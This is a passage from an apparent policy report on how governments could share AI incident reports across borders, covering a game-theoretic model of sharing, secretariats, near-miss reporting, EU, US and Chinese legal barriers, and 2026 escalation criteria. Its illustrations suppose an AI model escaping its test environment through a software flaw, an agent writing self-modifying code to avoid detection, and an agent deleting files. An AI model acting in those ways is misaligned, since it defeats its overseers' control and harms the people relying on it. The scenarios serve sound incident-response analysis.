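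The same problem arises with infectious disease. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, treat outbreak warnings as a global public good, which benefits countries whether or not they helped pay for it. But legal duties to report are weak, so disclosure depends on each country's self-interest. Reporting an outbreak may bring a country vaccines, or restrictions on trade and travel, as *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* notes. *Concealing Disease*, an analysis of how promptly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014, found evidence that unwillingness to report, as well as poor surveillance, delayed some reports. Common forms and contact lists would do little to persuade a government that knows about an AI incident and prefers not to disclose it.

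### What a report about a frontier model gives away

Suppose a British developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model escapes its closed test environment through an unknown flaw in widely used server software. Staff notice nine hours later and tell the British government. Indian companies run the same software, so India would benefit from a warning.

India would also learn from a full report that the model can find software flaws that human experts have missed, a capability the developer may not have announced. It would learn how the flaw works and could use it against others until the software's maker fixes it. A thief could learn from the nine hours roughly how long an intruder can work at the company unobserved. If the report listed the organisations at risk, it might also reveal that the British tax office depends on this one developer, a dependence that a hostile state could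 exploit in a dispute.

Commercial fears can also discourage sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* explains that American firms sometimes hide cyberattacks because they worry about losing sales, hurting their share price or helping a competitor. A government with only one or two leading AI companies may worry about the same things on their behalf.

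*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. Sharing the full British report could do all three. Yet RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that incident reporting is a safer subject for the United States and China than technical cooperation. These views are compatible because the risk depends on how much detail is shared. A notice that a model escaped and the company has contained it gives away very little, but sharing a log of how the model found the flaw amounts to technical cooperation.

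### Two states and one report each: an illustration

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows when sharing can last. In each period, Britain and India each have one incident report. Sending a report lowers the sender's payoff by c = 2 and raises the receiver's by b = 10. If both share, each gains 8. If India shares and Britain withholds, Britain gains 10 and India loses 2. Whatever India does, Britain does better by 2 if it withholds, and India faces the same choice. A single round is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both withhold and gain nothing.

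The calculation changes if the two states expect to exchange reports repeatedly and any withholding ends the exchange for good. The weight a state gives to a gain in the next period, compared with the same gain now, is δ, which lies between 0 and 1. A state that keeps sharing gets 8 + 8δ + 8δ² + … = 8/(1 − δ). A state that withholds gets 10 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 8/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ 0.20, a condition that even a fairly short-sighted government would meet. In general, the condition is δ ≥ c/b.

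But the test assumes that India always notices when Britain withholds. Secrecy makes this unlikely. Walsh's *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing* explains that intelligence agencies hide their sources and mostly show partners finished analysis, so a partner can rarely tell what is missing. A government that suspects cheating also can't easily complain in public, because it would have to reveal what the two sides had agreed to share.

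Let q be the chance that India notices a withheld incident. Britain can now withhold and keep receiving Indian reports until India notices. While Britain withholds, the exchange survives each period with probability 1 − q, so withholding is worth 10/(1 − δ(1 − q)), and Britain will keep sharing only if δ ≥ c/(c + q(b − c)). If India notices one withheld incident in four, the minimum δ rises from 0.20 to 0.50. For failures that a company catches in its own tests, one in twenty may be more realistic, which raises the minimum to 0.83.

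Rivalry also raises the bound. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) points out that if a firm profits when a competitor suffers a breach, this alone gives it a reason not to share security information. The paper leaves that motive out of its model, but we can add it here by having each state subtract r times the other's gain from its own. With r = 0.5, mutual sharing is worth only 4 to each state, while withholding from a partner who shares is worth 11, because the partner's loss of 2 now counts as a gain of 1. If each state always notices withholding, the condition is δ ≥ (c + rb)/(b + rc), or about 0.64. At r = 1, states care only about who is ahead, and the bound reaches 1, so no amount of patience is enough to sustain sharing.

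| What the two states face | Condition for sharing to hold | Lowest δ with b = 10 and c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each always notices withholding | c/b | 0.20 |
| Each notices one case in four (q = 0.25) | c/(c + q(b − c)) | 0.50 |
| Each always notices, but subtracts half of the other's gain (r = 0.5) | (c + rb)/(b + rc) | 0.64 |
| Secrecy and rivalry together | (c + rb)/(c + rb + q(1 − r)(b − c)) | 0.88 |

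### The security dilemma

States can end up with a high r even if neither wants to harm the other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defines the dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy before the First World War to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any country with a coast. A collection of AI incident reports would similarly be useful for both defence and attack. India might collect reports of escaped models to protect its own networks, and would also learn how to attack someone else's. British officials could not tell from the collection whether India planned to use it for defence or attack.

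Fear of exploitation drives the dilemma most strongly, according to Jervis. States that would lose little if cheated can wait and see what the other side does, so an exchange is more likely to succeed if it begins with reports that would do little damage if misused. He also observes that leaders cannot bind their successors. That lowers δ, the value a government places on future reports, because it may doubt they will arrive. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre near Beijing ten years ago, but competition between them has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that helps to keep the experts talking.

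For some incidents r is negative, because one state becomes safer when its rival does. RAND's example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, on which the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. If a state counts even a fifth of the receiver's gain as its own (r = −0.2), it loses nothing overall by sending a report in a single round, so it needs no promise about the future. Warnings about an AI agent spreading through networks in several countries may be of this kind, but reports about how a company guards its models probably aren't.

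### What the model leaves out

Patience makes sharing possible in the model but does not guarantee it. If two patient states each expect the other to stay silent, both will stay silent, and neither can do better by sharing alone. The model also assumes that sending any report does the sender the same harm, while real governments mostly handle routine reports and occasionally an alarming one. If sending a single unexpected report would lower Britain's payoff by 12 instead of 2, Britain would share it only if δ were at least 0.60. A government with δ at 0.50 could therefore report routine faults for years and then withhold a report that an AI model had been stolen.

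In the model, a government that sends no report has always chosen to withhold one. In practice, Britain may have nothing to send because the company has told it nothing, and India would be foolish to end the exchange over that. India would do better to ask first and stop sharing only after repeated evasions. Reports in the model are also always true, whereas Walsh describes senders who fabricate intelligence or exaggerate the quality of their sources. Walsh also describes recipients who pass secrets to third parties, either deliberately or because a spy works in their office. In *Article Review 152*, Walsh (2021) considers why even aligned states sometimes deceive one another.

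In a group of twenty governments, a report that helps one rival a little also helps eighteen others, so rivalry with any one state should matter less than it does in a pair. But a member that doesn't report is also harder to notice.

### Free-riding, and what countries without developers can offer

Chile has no frontier developer, so it would receive warnings about how AI models fail in testing but could send almost none in return. In the model, a government that sends warnings and gets none back always loses 2, however much it values future payoffs.

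Gordon and colleagues analyse a related problem among firms that share security information. Sharing lets each firm reach the same level of protection for less money, and all of them can gain. But without further incentives, each firm tries to rely on the others' spending, and together they invest too little. A government might similarly close its own AI testing laboratory because it expects warnings from Britain's.

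Lower spending does not prove free-riding, though. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* finds that countries in these networks spend less on defence, and that the data are more consistent with efficiency than with free-riding. Similarly, if Britain has already run a test well, Chile can save money by not repeating it.

Countries without AI developers also have incidents to report, since they have users and victims. A bank in Santiago may be the first to see an AI agent send payments to the wrong accounts, perhaps because the agent misreads a Chilean date format. The developer's logs might show only that the transfers succeeded. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the main American database and added information to another 7% that had come from other sources.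 Walsh similarly argues that the United States could have collected intelligence in West Germany by itself after 1945, but that working with Germans who knew the country was more efficient.

This reply is convincing for harm that happens after release, provided that Chile has some way to collect reports from its banks. It doesn't work for failures inside a laboratory, because Chile will still only receive reports of those. In return, Chile could offer to test AI models in Spanish or give diplomatic support. Britain hoped for a similar exchange after the Second World War, when it kept sending intelligence to the United States partly in the hope of getting help with atomic weapons.

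Members of a confidential exchange could also expel a country that never contributes, since they choose who receives the reports, whereas a published warning is open to everyone. This threat is weak because an expelled country would miss warnings and keep running faulty agents, which might then cause damage elsewhere. Even so, some national cyber teams do bargain this way, sharing information when they expect something in return.

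Losing one large contributor may damage an exchange more than any number of small free-riders. Under a 2015 law, the US cybersecurity agency CISA runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a service that passes technical traces of attacks between government and companies. The number of traces shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022 because one important federal agency stopped contributing, citing unspecified security concerns, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* reports that participants fell from 304 to 135 over the same period, partly because CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping them. In September 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that CISA still had no final plan for the service's future (DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025)).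 An international exchange of reports on frontier AI would depend as heavily on the United States as this domestic service did on one agency, and could shrink just as fast if the United States stopped contributing.

### Graded access and delayed release

Most remedies try to reduce the drawbacks of sending a report without making the report much less useful. Graded access, which Thurnherr proposed for the AI safety institutes, does this by limiting who sees the full report. Two of the safeguards Walsh lists for intelligence agreements fit this approach. Partners can limit sharing to topics where their interests align, and they can specify in advance exactly what they will send.

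The governments a sender trusts may not be the ones that need to act. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson give the example of the IAEA's board, where the United States might trust only Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret nuclear programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia. In the case of the escaped model, Britain might send the full report to Australia while the vulnerable servers are in India.

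Walsh thinks wary states can cooperate more closely if one partner accepts supervision by the other, as West Germany accepted American oversight of its intelligence service. Bock, in *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, examined two other cases and found little support for this explanation and more for the idea that democracies trust one another because they recognise each other as democracies. Supervision seems a poor basis for sharing AI incident reports in any case, since few governments would let a foreign one inspect their leading developer.

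Delay works well for some reports. Carnegie and Carson note that states and firms may be comfortable revealing sensitive information once it is dated. If Britain waits thirty days, until the software's maker has repaired the flaw, the harm from reporting might fall from 2 to 0.5 and the report's value from 10 to 6. The lowest δ then drops from 0.20 to 0.08. If a faulty agent is emptying bank accounts, however, waiting thirty days would destroy nearly all the report's value. A fixed delay therefore suits a database of past cases, with an exception for ongoing dangers.

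### Summaries without technical detail

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* recommends that governments send a short summary with a model card (a standard description of the model), the nature of the failure, whether the developer has contained it, its impact and any follow-up measures. This would protect most of the secrets in the British report.

Carnegie and Carson object to such "scrubbed" disclosures because the missing details are often what made the information useful, and because recipients tend to distrust a bare conclusion from a government with a stake in the matter. The same loss of value can make sharing harder to sustain in the model. If a summary halves the cost to 1 but cuts the value from 10 to 4, the lowest δ rises from 0.20 to 0.25.

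The objections are weaker when the recipient can act on a summary without understanding the cause, as Kenya's hospitals could by switching off a faulty agent. A summary is much less useful to a laboratory that wants to know whether its own model could fail in the same way.

### A neutral secretariat

A secretariat could hold the details and give members only the conclusions. Carnegie and Carson compare such a body to a bank vault. A state hands over its sensitive material, a few vetted staff store it and check whether it supports the state's claim, and the organisation announces its findings. Britain could give the secretariat its full log, and India would learn only that the threat is real and that its companies should update their servers by Friday.

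*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) found that when the IAEA became better able to protect intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But those states gained from exposing other countries' violations, while a government that reports an AI incident is usually exposing a company in its own country.

Trade disputes are a closer comparison, because they involve a government's own firms. When Brazil accused Canada in 1998 of subsidising its aircraft industry, Canada held back much of the information that might have helped clear it. In a dispute with the EU, South Korea refused to reveal its shipbuilders' input costs, saying that competitors would benefit. Outsiders could not tell whether this was the real reason. If governments guard company secrets even when disclosure might win them a case, they will want strong protection before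 they hand over an AI developer's logs.

Carnegie and Carson's interviews suggest that leaks from the bodies they studied are rare, and that small secretariats with narrow tasks keep secrets better than the large UN bureaucracy. One official admitted that members expect a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Members still use those systems because most other states can't get in. A collection of ways to defeat frontier models would be a more tempting target than most trade files, and the few states able to steal it might be the ones that worry contributors most.

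The secretariat would face risks too. Acton (2014) writes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that sharing intelligence endangers both the agencies that supply it and the organisations that verify arms control agreements, but that verification needs it. A government could, for instance, give the secretariat a misleading account of a competitor's model. Staff would need enough expertise to test such claims and no commercial interest in the result. The bilateral US-China proposal looks weak on commercial independence because competing developers from the two countries would review the reports together.

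### Reports of near misses without blame

Near misses are easier to admit than harmful incidents because nobody has been harmed, and they are much more common. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that in medicine they are up to 300 times as common. Frequent small exchanges are also less risky. Jervis argues of bargains in general that if states divide one large transaction into a series of small ones, each can see whether the other is cooperating and loses little if it isn't.

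In the model, how often governments exchange reports can determine whether the exchange lasts. If a government values a gain one year away at half as much as a gain today, an annual exchange between rivals fails, because its δ of 0.50 is below the 0.64 they need. If the same government exchanges near misses every month, and the losses and gains from sharing keep the same proportions, its monthly δ is about 0.94, which is enough even for the case in the table that combines secrecy and rivalry. But near misses are the easiest incidents to hide. If a rival notices only one in twenty, the minimum δ rises to 0.97, and the monthly exchange fails too.

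Aviation has the best-known reporting system of this kind. American pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit than railways, because they compete so fiercely.

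Between states, blame takes the form of bans on a product, public accusations or sanctions. Under the bilateral proposal, reports would be voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, which would encourage honest governments to report but would not penalize silent ones. A receiving government could instead offer leniency only for incidents that are reported to it. India might promise not to ban a model over any near miss that Britain reports within a week, but make no such promise about near misses that India discovers itself. Laxminarayan and Malani consider a harsher version for disease, in which trading partners impose sanctions because they fear an outbreak, without waiting for a confirmed report. If foreign buyers would drop a model on suspicion alone, its home government would have less to gain by keeping quiet.

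## Legal routes and legal barriers for sending incident data abroad

A government that wants to share an incident report abroad needs a lawful way to send it. These reports often contain a company's technical details or a patient's own words, and many of the laws that protect this material predate the idea of exchanging AI incident reports.

### From a phone call to a treaty

Governments can use at least five kinds of instrument. The stronger ones generally take longer to agree but allow more.

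| Instrument | What it permits | Does it bind? | Who can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal contact | Facts that no law or contract protects | No | Nobody needs to |
| Memorandum of understanding | Regular exchange within existing law | Usually not | Ministers or heads of agencies |
| Regulators' cooperation agreement | Confidential files, if each regulator's own law allows it | Often not | The regulators |
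| Agreement on classified information | Secrets, between officials with clearance | Yes, on how to protect them | Governments, or the EU |
| Treaty | Whatever the states agree, including a duty to notify | Yes | Heads of state or government, foreign ministers, or someone they authorise |

Informal contact is enough for many warnings. If a Spanish official notices that a customs program has started to clear banned pesticides, she can phone her counterpart in Portugal and tell him to check his own country's program, but she can't share the developer's confidential report with him.

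The memorandum between the British and American AI safety institutes provides for more regular contact. Britain's technology secretary and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed it on 1 April 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), states that the institutes "intend to" run at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. They also intend to share information across all their activities, but only in accordance with national laws, regulations and contracts. The mention of contracts could matter a great deal, because if a developer let the British institute test a model only on condition that the results stayed in Britain, the memorandum would not override that.

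Financial regulators that join a multilateral memorandum run by IOSCO, their international association, can ask one another for bank and trading records. The memorandum isn't legally binding, but a regulator can join only after showing that its own country's law lets it answer such requests. An AI version would therefore require national parliaments to first give regulators the legal power to share incident data.

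Agreements on classified information set binding rules for how each side must store and handle the other's secrets, but they don't require either side to send anything. The EU has such agreements with the United States, from 2007, and Britain, from 2020. Only a treaty, like the nuclear accident convention, can reliably create a duty to notify.

### Trade secrets and the EU's AI Act

Article 78 of the AI Act is the main obstacle to a European authority sending incident data abroad. It requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code (SpringLex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security, criminal proceedings and classified information to the interests officials should protect.

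Two paragraphs of the article, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces in full, allow some information to be shared abroad. Paragraph 4 preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, but gives them no new powers. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", where necessary, if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

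Read strictly, the wording of paragraph 5 appears to exclude the offices best able to understand a report, because neither the British AI Security Institute nor CAISI is a regulator. A Dutch authority might be able to send a confidential description of a faulty model to the British medicines regulator but not to the AI Security Institute, which could reproduce the fault.

Companies can also make the problem worse by labelling too much as secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) noted that trade secrecy claims make the Act harder to enforce, although Article 78 protects only legitimate claims. If a company marks every page of a report confidential, an official has to decide which claims are justified before sending any of it abroad, which delays sharing in an emergency.

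### Names, transcripts and the GDPR

Logs from AI systems contain a lot of personal data, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and agents read their email. The AI Act keeps EU data protection law in force for this data (Article 2(7), in the text collected by ETO AGORA, an online archive of AI laws).

A country that receives personal data from the EU must offer "essential equivalence", which the Atlantic Council (2026) explains as substantially the same protection as in the EU. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives authorities three main routes:

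- Under Article 45, the Commission can decide that a country's protection is adequate, and data can then flow there without special permission.
- Under Article 46, two public bodies can agree on safeguards, either in a binding instrument or in an administrative arrangement that a data protection authority approves.
- Under Article 49, an authority can send data in exceptional cases, such as for important reasons of public interest or to save a life.

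Under the third route, a public authority using its official powers can't rely on a person's consent, even if that person is the victim of an incident and wants it made public. The regulation's recitals list exchanges between financial supervisors and the tracing of infectious diseases as examples of public interest. They do not mention AI incidents, though a law or treaty could establish that sharing incident data is in the public interest. The AI Office, as part of the Commission, follows a separate regulation with very similar transfer rules.

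Removing the personal data is usually easier, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. But deleting a name may not make a transcript anonymous. If it mentions a mayor with a rare blood disease, people in the region could still work out who it is.

### Protections that stop at the border

A company may accept the risk of reporting at home because the law limits what can happen to its report. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, for example, exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests. Filing a report does not waive legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with lawyers out of court, and nobody can sue a company just for filing. Federal, state, local and tribal governments generally can't base a penalty on the report alone.

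None of this would bind a French regulator that received a copy. The regulator could open an investigation, and a journalist could request the document under French law.

Freedom-of-information laws have exemptions that can keep shared incident reports private. British law protects information that another state supplied in confidence, but officials must weigh confidentiality against the public interest in disclosure. American law protects confidential commercial information and properly classified material. An official can tell a foreign partner that a report will probably stay private, but can't always promise it.

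Privilege matters most for the part of a report that explains the cause. In American courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged document to a government agency usually loses the privilege against everyone else, including people who are suing it. The facts of an incident are not privileged, so the company can report that its agent deleted 4,000 files without losing any privilege, but it will be more reluctant to include its lawyers' analysis of which manager ignored a warning.

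The AI companies have addressed some of these fears in sharing information with one another. Under a 2025 agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, such as detecting threats, testing models and improving safeguards. The forum designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. Governments could write a similar list, but they would also have to decide whether the recipient may fine the company or ban its product, since governments have these powers and the companies did not.

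Some laws list who may receive an incident report. California's frontier AI law lets the state's emergency office and attorney general pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Foreign governments are not on the list, so Britain would probably have to get a Californian report through the US federal government.

### Classification and originator control

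A single classified sentence can make a whole incident report hard to share. If an intelligence agency adds a line about who stole a model, officials may give the entire document that line's classification, and a foreign health regulator without clearance could not read any of it. An AI incident office could avoid this by putting the attacker's identity in a separate annex.

Originator control, which requires the supplier's consent before information is passed on, can add a further step. The AI Act has a weaker version for systems that police, border and asylum authorities use. When disclosure would endanger public or national security, an authority must consult whoever supplied the information but does not need their consent. Some technical documentation for these systems must stay with the agency that developed them. Access to it requires the appropriate security clearance, according to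 artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. A foreign partner could therefore receive an account of what went wrong but would rarely receive the documentation needed to check it.

### Export controls on technical data

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. American and European rules can require a licence to export certain technology for making intrusion software, which is used to break into computers. These rules could cover an incident report that fully describes how an AI agent built such software.

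Governments have solved part of this problem for cyber incidents. In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 states coordinate their export controls, exempted vulnerability disclosure and "cyber incident response" from the controls on intrusion-software technology. The exemption covers the exchange of necessary information with the people responsible for fixing an incident. It would probably apply to information about an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, but it would not apply to information about a model that explains how to culture a dangerous virus, because that failure does not involve intrusion software.

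### China's data and secrecy laws

Several Chinese laws restrict sending information abroad. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires extra checks before companies export "important data", and is stricter about "core data", which bears on national security and vital parts of the economy. Under Article 36, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. The EU's AI Office can fine companies, so Chinese lawyers might well count it as a law enforcement body. The two laws would then be hard to reconcile, because the AI Act allows confidential material to be shared only with regulators, while the Data Security Law would be strictest about sharing with them.

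China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers secrets in science and technology. If an AI agent disrupted a Chinese power grid, officials could classify the details before anyone drafted a notice. Separate rules, in force since 2021, forbid sharing details of unpublished software flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If those rules treat an AI model as a network product, a Chinese company that found a weakness in an American model could tell the developer but not the American government.

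China has no general AI law that might settle these questions. The legislature included one in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared by the time of Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export under any circumstances, and restricted ones, which must be reviewed first.

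The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and alters malicious code. According to the Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also prohibit exporting the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. It would restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

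*China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026) gives the thresholds for restricted models. A model's core technology is covered if the model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Agents are covered if, for example, they can choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools at least 90% of the time.

The ministry excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers from the controls. In Rong's examples, the controls would hardly affect DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though it ranks in the top ten, because its developer has published the complete weights. ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, gets no exemption because it is closed.

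Foreigners could also keep using controlled models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign institute could therefore keep testing a Chinese model this way and report its findings without receiving anything the catalogue covers.

The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register since the day of the announcement and will have to until the final catalogue takes effect. The requirement covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, changes of control to a foreign owner, and any other cases the ministry specifies. Exporters must name the recipient, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October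 to release models openly and license them overseas.

### Could an incident report count as a technology export?

The announcement does not mention incident reports, so whether it covers them is a matter of inference. In answers to reporters, published by the financial site Jinrongjie as *Commerce Ministry Responds on the Export Catalogue* (2026), the ministry said the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Sending a notice that a company in Shenzhen lost control of an agent for three hours would not transfer any technology. China's regulations on technology trade support this reading, since they define an export as a transfer through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. A lawyer might argue that a standing exchange of technical reports counts as such cooperation, but a single warning hardly would.

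A detailed report is riskier. Suppose the Shenzhen agent found an unknown flaw in hospital software and wrote a program that changed its own code to avoid detection. Explaining how the agent found the flaw could reveal a restricted technology, and explaining how it made the program could reveal a prohibited one, for which no licence exists. The company could probably still share a sample of the program, or the hash that identifies the file, because neither shows how to build the system that produced the program.

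China's export controls may restrict incident sharing more in practice than their wording requires, because exporters have to judge for themselves whether the rules cover them. A cautious lawyer would tell a Chinese company to ask the responsible ministry and share nothing with a foreign government until it replied. The controls would hinder the Chinese government much less, since its own ministries decide what to approve.

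Beijing could remove the doubt by adding one sentence about incident reporting. The ministry already plans automatic licences for cases such as open-source releases, joint research using foreign resources and work on international standards. It also promises easier exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated. The ministry's explanation doesn't list incident reporting among the cases that qualify.

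### One report and three destinations

Suppose that in 2028 a man in Utrecht describes his chest pain to an AI assistant that decides how urgently patients need care. After a long conversation, the assistant tells him to rest. He then has a heart attack but survives. The Dutch authority receives the transcript, his name and date of birth, and the developer's explanation that the model loses its emergency instructions after about forty messages. Hospitals in Britain, the United States and China use the same assistant.

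The table is an inference from the provisions above, which nobody has tested on such a report. It assumes that Dutch law gives the authority a general power to contact foreign governments.

| Part of the report | To the UK | To the US | To China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning with the product's name, version and advice to stop using it | Yes, since it contains nothing confidential | Yes | Yes |
| Transcript that can no longer identify the man | Yes under the GDPR; Article 78 still protects any trade secret it reveals | Same as the UK | Same as the UK |
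| Developer's explanation of the weakness | To a regulator with an Article 78(5) arrangement, or if the developer agrees | Same as the UK | In practice, only if the developer agrees |
| Name and date of birth | Yes under the adequacy decision, if Britain needs them | Only with Article 46 safeguards or in an exceptional case | Only in an exceptional case |

The three countries differ most clearly on the personal data. The Commission recognised British data protection as adequate in 2021 and renewed the decision in December 2025. Its decision on the United States covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme, so a Dutch authority cannot rely on it to send personal data to an American agency. China has no adequacy decision. But foreign officials would seldom need the man's name, so in most cases the Dutch authority should withhold it from all three.

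The transcript needs more care than the table indicates because, even without personal details, its length could reveal that the model fails after forty messages. The authority could send only the last few messages, or write that the assistant "may miss emergencies in long conversations". That warning would let doctors in Shanghai immediately tell patients to keep their chats short, while revealing little that a competitor could use.

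### Clauses that already allow foreign sharing

Other fields of law have clearer rules for such exchanges. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, lets national CERTs exchange relevant information with their counterparts outside the EU, including personal data where EU data protection law allows it. The directive also mentions the Traffic Light Protocol. CERTs could already use these rules to share a report of an AI agent's break-in at a foreign company, but not a report of the medical assistant's failure, unless someone had attacked the assistant.

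Banking law handles secrecy better. European supervisors can conclude agreements with foreign supervisors whose duty of secrecy is at least equivalent to their own. To share information from another member state, they need that state's express consent, so the law requires originator control. Under an American statute, a bank that gives documents to a foreign banking authority as part of supervision keeps its privilege against everyone else. AI companies have no comparable protection when they write to a foreign institute.

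Product safety law is the most relevant route for sharing reports with China. The EU's 2023 regulation allows the Commission to exchange information with foreign authorities, either in specific cases or regularly under an administrative arrangement, provided the exchange is reciprocal and confidential. The Commission and China had already set up a system in 2006 through which the Commission sends notices about dangerous Chinese-made goods, and Chinese authorities trace the manufacturers and report back. The notices concern products such as toys and chargers. Like the warning about the medical assistant, they need to contain little more than what the product is, what is wrong with it and what to do.

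## Which incidents should be passed to other governments: the 2026 criteria and their test

A Dutch authority that is legally allowed to warn other countries about a faulty medical assistant still has to decide whether one heart attack in Utrecht justifies a warning. If governments pass on every incident, officials abroad will stop reading the reports, but if governments wait for a disaster, the warnings will come too late. The most detailed attempt to set a threshold is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), by six researchers at The Future Society and a taskforce run by Arcadia Impact. It sets out eight criteria and tests them on ten incidents. The team's shorter paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, reports the same test.

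The researchers started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries. They dropped intent, for example, because officials rarely know it in the first hours of an incident and the international health rules work without it. Leaving it out speeds up the decision, but also helps explain why the criteria don't cover the danger that another state will mistake an accident for an attack.

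### Eight questions in order

An official works through the questions until an answer determines whether to escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. Escalating an incident means calling for an international response. An alert gives other governments information or offers help to a country that cannot cope alone. If the official discards the incident, no international action follows, though national authorities may still pursue it.

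| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | Discard if officials are fairly confident that it did not |
| 2. Is the system in scope? | Continue; the researchers propose no excluded fields |
| 3. Did AI give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has a dangerous model's weights leaked, without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct or stop its system? | Escalate if any answer is yes |
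| 4. Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, add up the harm before continuing |
| 5. Does the harm reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any of ten categories? | Escalate if so |
| 6. Does the incident's spread call for international action? | Escalate if officials confirm harm in two countries, or if harm is spreading across borders and is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain it; alert if it is spreading across borders but neither applies |
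| 7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? | Escalate if so |
| 8. Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, and could other developers' or countries' systems fail in the same way? | Alert if both are true; otherwise discard |

Question 6 sets no minimum level of harm. If the pharmacy software caused a day of nausea for one customer in Portugal and one in Brazil, the rule would call for an international response. Officials would probably ignore the rule in such a case, so it would not be binding in practice.

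### Three choices that differ from current AI law

Under question 3, a government escalates without waiting for confirmed harm. The idea comes from the always-notify list in the health regulations. Gomez and colleagues reserve question 3 for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results, as with a stolen model.

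Question 4 requires grouping incidents, an approach taken mainly from finance. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms add up related computer incidents that share a root cause or fall within a rolling six-month period. The 2026 criteria use shorter periods for AI: about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical component, 60 for similar uses or groups of users, and 90 for the same behavior in different models, since reports from separate companies take longer to accumulate.

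Question 7 makes irreversibility a separate test, which no existing AI regime does. The EU's AI Act mentions it only for disruption of critical infrastructure. Outside AI, WHO's guidance on rapid risk assessment comes closest. It counts lasting harm to patients, such as death or disability, when rating an event's severity, but not as a separate reason to escalate. DORA makes financial firms set targets for how fast they must restore a system and the most data they can lose, but it has no test for whether customers recover.

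The researchers measure irreversibility as D, the share of the change that nobody can undo, from 0 to 1. Officials estimate it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the damage to society. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for everything that depends on control. Early on, officials use the highest value that fits the evidence, because playing down an incident too soon can make some responses impossible.

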